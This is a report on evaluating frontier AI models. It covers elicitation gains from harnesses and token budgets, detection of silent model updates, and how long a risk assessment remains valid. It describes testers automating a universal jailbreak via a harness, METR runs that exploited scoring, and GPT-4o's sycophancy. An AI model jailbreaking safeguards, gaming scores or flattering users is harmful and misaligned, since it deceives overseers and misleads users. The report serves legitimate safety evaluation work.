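| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks from 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Data | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote and solved | over 22 on programming | 0.04% | unchanged |

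Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same work, describes the gains as equal to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. At fivefold growth a year, that is one to two years of growth in the largest training runs. Some gains took more compute. Fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific papers, for example, took about 10% as much as pre-training. Two of the examples in the table, tools and data, change the model's weights, so only people who can fine-tune the model can use them.

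The gains were often narrow. When people judged the answers, teaching a model to follow instructions helped as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of more than 3,900, but it brought no improvement on many standard language benchmarks. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to test it where it works well, which inflates the published figures.

Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. The product for the tool, prompting and verifier examples would be 4,680, equivalent to more than five years of growth in training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspected strongly diminishing returns from combining techniques but had too little data to measure them. The one detailed case they reproduce supports this. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a programming model, and its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the steps lowered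 it slightly.

### Attempts at a forecast

Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the 2023 data to look for a trend in how fast such gains accumulate after a release. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how techniques combine, and testing models directly on dangerous tasks instead of converting gains into training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate "high-elicitation" forecasts for models with more help from their harness. The underlying results came from very different harnesses, and the paper suggests that adding a term for inference compute might make the forecasts more accurate.

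In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), researchers improved an agent's performance by more than 40% with under $36 of compute. The gains came mainly when a failed attack leaves the target unchanged and the attacker can try again. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, so an evaluator who allows one attempt per task may be measuring the safer of the two settings.

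None of this work gives a yearly rate that an evaluator could apply to a model released today. Directly measuring how much the model's score changes with the set-up is more reliable.

### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness can change the score even when the tasks stay the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an example from HAL, a project that evaluates agents. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changed both the measured performance and the cost. A shared harness is fair for comparing models, but a risk assessment needs the strongest harness available, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral one.

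The way a harness manages context can greatly affect a model's results in security tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness compacted the model's context. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI is describing its own product and benefits if evaluators use its software, but the CORE-Bench example also shows that results depend on the harness.

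Tuning the compaction settings seems to matter less than having compaction at all. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows and found that task performance hardly changed as the threshold for compaction varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. No alternative consistently beat the default summary, including one that saved the full text to a file.

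Compaction also caused the agent to lose some of the rules it had been given, a side effect that task scores don't measure. The agent could reread its files after each summary, but the rules existed only in its context. A long-running agent may therefore remain able to do the work but lose an instruction about what it must not touch. An evaluator who adds compaction to draw out more capability should also check again that the agent follows its restrictions.

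A harness can weaken safeguards too. OpenAI reports that testers at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a pattern of text that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The testers then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place over many turns. A risk assessment that relies on a filter needs to account for this kind of automation.

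### What larger token budgets add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The harness compacted old context, and a model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. The table compares scores at the usual budget with scores at the largest one. For the first two benchmarks, which both test programming and computer work, "usual" means the top of the usual range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

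| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

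The average gain on TerminalBench was small, but the largest budget tested there was only 37% above the usual one, and scores were still rising nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. With this harness, HealthBench scores stayed almost flat even with a budget 625 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems, and the gains varied greatly between models.

The scores are also somewhat generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when nobody told the model which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Counting any right answer is reasonable for an attacker who can check each attempt, but it overstates the performance a patient would get from a medical chatbot.

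Larger token budgets substantially improve models' performance on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

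In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the same increase from new models would take 13 months. The 14-hour figure deserves some caution, because AISI says its tasks are barely long enough for the latest models and that it kept the smaller budget partly to make horizons measurable.

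A low token cap understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task takes a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, though with wide variation. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 2.5 million tokens, every model would have failed, including those able to finish the attack with a larger budget.

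The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who estimates the growth rate from low-budget tests will underestimate both the current model and the next one.

### Cheaper tokens and more of them

Growth in the industry's computing power lets users run an old model for longer than its evaluators did. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text. If the budget for a typical task grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about two years to rise 20-fold, the ratio between AISI's two caps.

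Total capacity is an imperfect guide to any one user's budget, since more people may share it. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but much of that fall can come from newer, smaller models that match older ones. The price of running the same weights may fall much more slowly, or even rise for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argued in May 2026 that a shortage was likely if demand kept growing at its current pace, particularly for agents with long contexts.

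The price of a single run hardly matters to a serious attacker. In AISI's tests, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators usually cap runs at a few million tokens out of habit and because they need to repeat many tasks, so the cap is a poor guide to what an attacker could afford. Cheaper tokens will matter more for very large efforts, such as thousands of attempts or single runs like those on Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software.

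Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, because a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase. The figure also measures total use, not the budget for one task. Still, it is a reason not to treat last year's normal usage as an upper limit.

### Fine-tuning by outsiders

Light fine-tuning is a borderline case because it produces new weights, but the original developer doesn't make them and may never learn of them. When weights are public, anyone with enough chips can fine-tune the model. Pre-training Qwen3-235B-A22B took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it with 1% of that compute would take about 34,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or roughly $67,000 at $2 an hour. Using 0.1%, the same share as in the 2023 tool-use example, would cost under $7,000. Paying people to write good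 training problems may cost more than renting the chips.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two effects that fine-tuning can have. Elicitation makes a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally, while creation lets it produce behaviour that was previously out of its reach. Imitation of examples and reinforcement learning can each have either effect, so the type of training doesn't determine which one has occurred.

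This distinction affects how long an evaluation stays valid. If the original model succeeds in 2 of 1,000 attempts, an evaluator can see the ability before anyone fine-tunes the model and can assume that training will make it more reliable. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and repeated sampling can't show what new training data would add. Evaluators assessing an open-weight model should therefore also fine-tune it themselves on relevant tasks.

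The open-weight models that outsiders can fine-tune keep improving. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An assessment of a closed model can ignore fine-tuning by outsiders as long as the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning and nobody steals the weights.

### Do newer models leave less to gain?

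Developers now train models to do much of what users once had to add. Step-by-step reasoning, a prompting technique in 2022, is now part of how most leading models work. If developers did this with every technique, a new model would already have those gains at release, and evaluators could worry less about later improvements.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On average the ten short runs did better, scoring 61% on Humanity's Last Exam compared with 42% for the long run. But the benefit was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did better with the one long run. Newer models also gained less from resubmitting answers on two benchmarks, partly because their first answers were right more often, which left less room to improve.

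Longer runs show the opposite pattern. Irregular and AISI found that older models levelled off early while newer ones kept improving at high budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer generations improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, while savings in tokens were smaller and less even. To benefit from a long run, a model has to keep track of its work and recover from mistakes, and newer models are better at both. The objection therefore applies to prompting tricks and repeated guessing but not to long runs in harnesses that manage context well. Gains measured in 2023 are a poor guide to a model released in 2026, and an evaluator who relied on them could overestimate or underestimate the newer model's gains.

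Absorption also stops at release. Later models may learn a technique invented next year, but a model already in use will not have absorbed it and can still gain from it.

### Testing at several budgets

An evaluator can measure much of the possible gain before release by testing the model at several budgets, without separate runs for each. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a single high limit, doesn't tell the agent about it, and records how much of it the agent has used when it solves each task. The evaluator can then calculate the success rate at every lower budget. If the agent knew its limit, it might work differently with a smaller one, and the success rates calculated for lower budgets would be wrong.

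The result is a curve of success against the logarithm of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues check whether it has flattened by calculating the slope over the last doubling:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They describe remaining growth as weak if the slope is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Suppose Larch's evaluators had used 2.5 million tokens for their original finding of 8 successes in 40 tasks. They now run every task five times with the March weights, the March harness and a limit of 40 million tokens:

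| Token budget | Average successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 8 |
| 5 million | 9 |
| 10 million | 11 |
| 20 million | 12 |
| 40 million | 13 |

The last doubling raised the success rate from 30% to 32.5%, so the curve is still rising by 8.3 points, or about 3 tasks, per tenfold increase. The evaluators should record a measured shortfall of 5 tasks, out of an original margin of 12, and note that a further tenfold increase would probably add about 3 more. At AISI's average cost of $10 a run, all 200 runs would cost about $2,000.

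A flat curve would have been weak evidence that growth had stopped, because a rise is much easier to detect in a small test than to rule out. With 200 runs, a single extra success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 1.7 points per tenfold increase in budget and fails the test for weak growth. Even with no extra successes, the true slope could be as high as 5 points, or 2 tasks, per tenfold increase.

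Evaluators also need to know why unsuccessful runs ended. In the McFadyen study, a third of TerminalBench runs without feedback used up all their tokens, so a larger budget might have helped. On HealthBench, almost every run ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. A time or step limit can also flatten a curve artificially.

Evaluators also need to check high scores, because some apparent successes come from shortcuts in the test. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded runs that had exploited the scoring. Without that check, an evaluator could mistake cheating for a capability revealed by a larger budget.

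Evaluators should say how they counted tokens. An agent sends most of its earlier text back to the model at every step, and some evaluators count this repeated text while others leave it out, so two reports could give very different budgets for the same amount of work. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), the choice moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

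Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, is useful alongside the curve. If each run costs $10 and 5% succeed, each success costs $200 on average, a small sum for most attackers even though the success rate looks low. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises as money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets the most successes for their money at the budget where this cost is lowest, but the hardest tasks may need a larger budget.

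The measured shortfall applies only to the harness the evaluators used. Larch's July harness raised the March weights' score from 8 to 15 at the original token budget. Since it also lets the model test an attack and retry, the score may rise faster with more tokens. The evaluators would have to run the July harness at larger budgets to measure this, because adding the 5 tasks gained from more tokens to the 7 gained from the harness could count some tasks twice or miss tasks that need both.

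## Detecting changes to the model behind an unchanged name

A measurement of gains with fixed weights is valid only if the weights haven't changed. An evaluator who has a copy of the weights can check this, but one who uses the developer's servers requests a model by name, and the developer decides which model responds. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers often update the model behind a name without changing the name.

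### Capability and behaviour

A model's capabilities are the things it can do if someone prompts it well. Its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Some changes to a service affect both, and others affect only behaviour:

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer swaps in a checkpoint with more training | Capability and behaviour |
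| Routing | Some requests go to a smaller or older model | Capability and behaviour, for those requests |
| Inference settings | The model reasons for less time by default | Capability in ordinary use |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A new line asks for shorter answers | Mostly behaviour, though scores may fall |
| Safety filters | A classifier blocks more requests | Behaviour only |
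| Serving software | A bug garbles some of the output | Usually worse performance |

A change in behaviour alone can still invalidate a risk assessment. If the assessment relies on a filter and the developer loosens the filter, attackers gain access to abilities the model already had.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes is now mainly of historical interest, but its mistakes are still easy to make. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

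| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Programs that an automatic judge accepted | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The score fell from 52% to 10% because of a change in formatting rather than a loss of programming ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the judge couldn't run. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. Formatting can also make a model appear to improve. On a test that used GPT-4 inside a question-answering program, the score rose from 1% to 38%, partly because the March version had found answers but written them in a form the program couldn't read.

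The test with prime numbers drew more criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", with neither really checking for factors. The study's later version, which the table uses, includes 500 composites and still shows a large drop.

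That doesn't fully answer the objection. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range the study used are even or end in 5. A model that used only the last digit, calling these numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84%, the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors from their own test to rule out this kind of shortcut.

They concluded that the study showed changed behaviour and no loss of capability. They expected capability to stay much the same between updates because it came from pre-training, which developers don't repeat, while fine-tuning mainly affected behaviour. That assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is unsafe now that developers add a good deal of capability through reinforcement learning after pre-training.

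### Updates and faults that developers missed

Developers have much better access to their own models than outsiders do, but they still miss changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more inclined to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name within a year.

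Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It suspects that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together caused the sycophancy. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

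Performance can also fall without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the compiler for Google's chips, could make the model discard the most probable next token.

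The first fault began on 5 August and initially misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. An evaluator who sent 100 separate questions at that point had a 45% chance that none would be misrouted. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would have dropped by less than a point. On 31 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared. Its own evaluations had been too noisy to show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

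A similar case in March and April 2026 involved only the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, then a bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn, and then a new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line, but broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic says the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models directly, wasn't affected. Evaluators who tested only through the API would have missed all three changes.

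Models with the same name can behave very differently in an API and a consumer product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT models in which another AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. They also tested one API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, twice in two months, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Users can infer from "latest" that the model may change, but not when.

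### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent case of a capability gain under one name is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the company considered the model too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first checkpoint's results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from exploring a network to taking it over completely. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It never finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems.

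In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished the Cooling Tower range before. AISI concluded that estimates of frontier capability can change noticeably without a new model release. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic changed between the checkpoints, or whether customers received the newer one.

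The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older checkpoint in April. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, 9 successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which would have required at least 9 successes from the newer checkpoint.

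The two checkpoints could still differ in capability despite the p-value of 0.37. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Even if the true success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, a comparison with ten attempts per checkpoint would reach significance only about 12% of the time.

The number of runs needed for each version depends on the old success rate a, the new rate b and their average m. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, it is approximately:

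runs = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (b − a)²

| Success rate rises from 30% to | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 42 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 40% | 356 |
| 35% | about 1,400 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and needs nearly 50 runs for the first row. Detecting smaller changes quickly becomes unaffordable on a test where each run may use 100 million tokens.

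The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, which shows without a significance test that it can finish that range. The completions don't prove that the older checkpoint couldn't, since a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time. If AISI also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, combining the results from both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is decent evidence of an improvement but doesn't meet the conventional 0.05 threshold.

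For a risk assessment, an evaluator should use the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 straight away. Waiting for a statistically significant difference would mean relying on an older, lower figure for a model that may be more dangerous, just because nobody had run enough tests. The p-value is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on further runs.

### Getting more from the same number of runs

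If a test contains many tasks, evaluators can detect smaller changes by comparing the versions task by task. Larch, the invented model from the first section, completed 8 of 40 tasks with its March weights and 16 with its June weights, using the same harness. Treated as two unrelated samples, these results give a p-value of 0.09. But if the June weights solved all 8 of the old tasks and 8 new ones, only 8 results changed. If the weights made no difference, each of those 8 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 8 going the same way would be only 0.008. If the June weights instead gained 10 tasks and lost 2, the p-value would be 0.04.

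The evaluators can only do this if they keep the result for every task. Averages also hide changes that cancel out. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by only about 4 points between March and June, but 12% of its answers changed.

Measuring partial progress helps too, especially when the test is one long task. On The Last Ones, counting completed steps distinguishes a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at the start.

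*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from one unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions had changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, so randomness couldn't explain most of the change. Kaplan also trains models on known amounts of harmful advice to check that his test can detect the resulting changes in behaviour. When the test finds no change, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

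### A routine for catching changes

Evaluators should first pin the version by requesting a dated one, and record the reasoning setting, system prompt, tools and test date with every result. Pinning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the configuration behind them. None of the six model names they followed, including dated ones, was stable enough for an evaluator to rely on. A new code is a reason to test again, but it may reflect only a harmless software update and doesn't show that the model has become better or worse. Providers also retire old versions, but saved full outputs can still serve as a baseline.

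Cheap automatic checks can run between full evaluations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because servers process several users' requests together and use different chips, so the method averages repeated samples and tests whether the averages have changed. In trials on small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

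Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the service OpenRouter return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for inputs whose responses shift sharply after even a tiny change in the model, then sends them repeatedly. If the weights are public, an auditor can also compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this approach to detect providers that secretly serve a compressed version. With a few hundred requests, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of cases. The method also has to allow for the many legitimate ways of serving one model, and it raised no more false alarms than expected on 26 honest endpoints.

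These checks can show that something changed, but not whether the model became more dangerous. To find that out, evaluators need a fixed set of private tasks that they rerun on a schedule and whenever a check signals a change. The tasks must be private because a developer could train on published ones, deliberately or not. Since a provider can also read the requests it receives, evaluators should hold some tasks back until they suspect a change.

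Frequent testing produces false alarms. With twelve independent comparisons a year and a significance threshold of 0.05, an evaluator would get at least one false alarm in 46% of years even if the model never changed. The evaluator should therefore follow a suspicious result with a second, larger run before concluding that the model has changed. In the meantime, the evaluator can treat the higher score as provisional.

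Graders should record wrong answers, refusals and unreadable output separately. If the score falls, they can strip out formatting, try new prompts and, where the developer allows it, test without the safety filters. A lower score doesn't show that an ability is gone until these attempts have failed to restore the score.

Evaluators should also test models at more than one reasoning setting. A company can change this setting quickly, as Anthropic's change to Claude Code shows, and results at one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour at another. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He tested no other reasoning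 models, so larger ones may behave differently.

Evaluators should ask for notice of changes as a condition of their work, whatever the law requires. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. A useful notice would give the date and the part of the service that changed, and would arrive while the old version is still available. Evaluators could then run both versions on the same tasks in the same week, with enough runs to detect a change as large as their safety margin.

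## Calculating how long an assessment stays valid

An evaluator who knows an assessment's safety margin can calculate when the assessment will stop being valid by estimating how fast rising capability uses up that margin. The calculation is an illustrative model of how the date depends on the margin and the growth rate, and it can't be more accurate than the estimates of those two quantities.

### The formula

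The margin M is a multiple of effective compute. If M is 4, a model would need four times the effective compute of the tested model to reach the level at which the conclusion changes. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it has grown by gᵗ after t years, and the margin runs out when gᵗ equals M. Taking logarithms gives:

years until the margin runs out = ln M ÷ ln g

Part of the margin may never have existed, because the test understated the model. If a bigger token budget or a better harness would have helped as much as multiplying effective compute by S, the evaluator subtracts this shortfall first. On a logarithmic scale, subtracting is the same as dividing M by S:

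years = (ln M − ln S) ÷ ln g = ln(M ÷ S) ÷ ln g

Large margins last for less time than their size suggests. With effective compute growing 15 times a year and no shortfall, the multiples that developers' own policies have used give these periods:

| Margin | Months until it runs out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 7.9 |

Each doubling of the margin adds the same 3.1 months. A developer that wanted a full year would need a margin of 15.

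### From a test score to a margin

Evaluators count completed tasks, so they have to convert their results into effective compute, which they can do by comparing the model with an older one from the same developer. Suppose Larch's developer had an earlier model, Alder, with a tenth of Larch's effective compute. With the same harness and token budget, Alder completed 2 of the 40 simulated intrusions and Larch completed 8, against a threshold of 20.

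Success rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so the evaluators convert them to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The log-odds are −2.94 for Alder and −1.39 for Larch, a rise of 1.56 for a tenfold increase in effective compute. A score of 20 of 40 has log-odds of 0, which is 1.39 above Larch. At the same rate, closing that gap would take 1.39 ÷ 1.56 = 0.89 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the margin is 10^0.89, or 7.8 times Larch's effective compute.

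When the evaluators raised the token budget, the March weights completed 13 tasks instead of 8. By the same method, 13 tasks is a factor of 2.9 below the threshold, so the shortfall from the lower budget was a factor of 2.6. With growth of 15 times a year, accounting for this shortfall cuts the time the assessment stays valid for Larch's successors from 9.1 months to 4.8.

The conversion is sensitive to small changes in the results. If Alder had completed one task fewer, the original margin would have been 4.1, which lasts 6 months. With one task more, it would have been 17, which lasts more than 12 months. Evaluators need results from several older models, or a much larger set of tasks, before they can rely much on a single value of M.

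### Covering a developer's next models

A developer may want one assessment to cover the models it builds over the following months. The relevant growth rate is then that of its own effective compute. Published estimates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency give the following periods for a margin of 4:

| Growth per year | Assumption | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Slowest growth in compute, no algorithmic progress | 12.0 |
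| 5x | Central estimate for compute, no algorithmic progress | 10.3 |
| 15x | Algorithms also improve threefold | 6.1 |
| 30x | Algorithms improve sixfold instead | 4.9 |
| 300x | Fastest published rates for both | 2.9 |

The fastest growth rate is 75 times the slowest, but the longest validity period is only about four times the shortest, so disagreements about algorithmic progress matter less here than in a long-range forecast. For an assessment of catastrophic risks, the developer should plan with a rate near the top of the range, because with a central estimate there is about an even chance that the margin will be gone by the calculated date.

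The developer's release schedule also matters because effective compute rises in steps, with each new model. If it grows 15-fold a year, a developer that releases a model every three months roughly doubles effective compute each time. A margin of 4 then covers the first successor and barely covers the second, which has 3.9 times the effective compute of the tested model. A developer that releases one model a year makes the whole 15-fold jump in one release, which uses up every margin in the first table.

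### The same weights after release

For a model whose weights stay fixed, the evaluator counts only gains that people make after release. Suppose the margin is sixfold and the measured shortfall is twofold, which leaves a threefold margin. If better harnesses, prompts and token budgets then raise effective compute fivefold each year, the remaining margin lasts ln 3 ÷ ln 5 years, or about 8 months.

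Fivefold yearly growth is an assumption, since nobody has measured the yearly rate of such gains. The same margin would last 19 months at twofold growth and 4.4 months at twentyfold growth.

These gains also arrive in steps. On the scale derived from Alder, the harness that appeared in July produced a 3.6-fold gain, because it raised the score of Larch's March weights from 8 tasks to 15 at the original token budget. Steady fivefold growth would have produced only a 1.7-fold gain between March and July. The evaluator can reasonably schedule a retest at 8 months, but one good harness could make the assessment out of date on the day the harness is published.

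### When open-weight models catch up

If an assessment compares the model with freely available ones, the useful number is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Epoch AI estimated this delay for general capability in May 2026. Three sources estimate it for cybersecurity: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder.

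| What the study compared | Delay |
|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| Time horizon on cyber tasks (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |

The 4-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The delay grows to 6 months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the leading model's. The average difference in scores was 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost 7 months to gain that many, which also supports the longer figure.

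*How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, AISI ran its own tests and found a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its estimate probably slightly overstates the closed models' lead, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open ones.

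The delay also varies within cybersecurity. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports test scores provided by Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3. In those figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. An assessment that assumes attackers lack help finding vulnerabilities may therefore already be out of date, while one about building working attacks will stay valid for a while longer.

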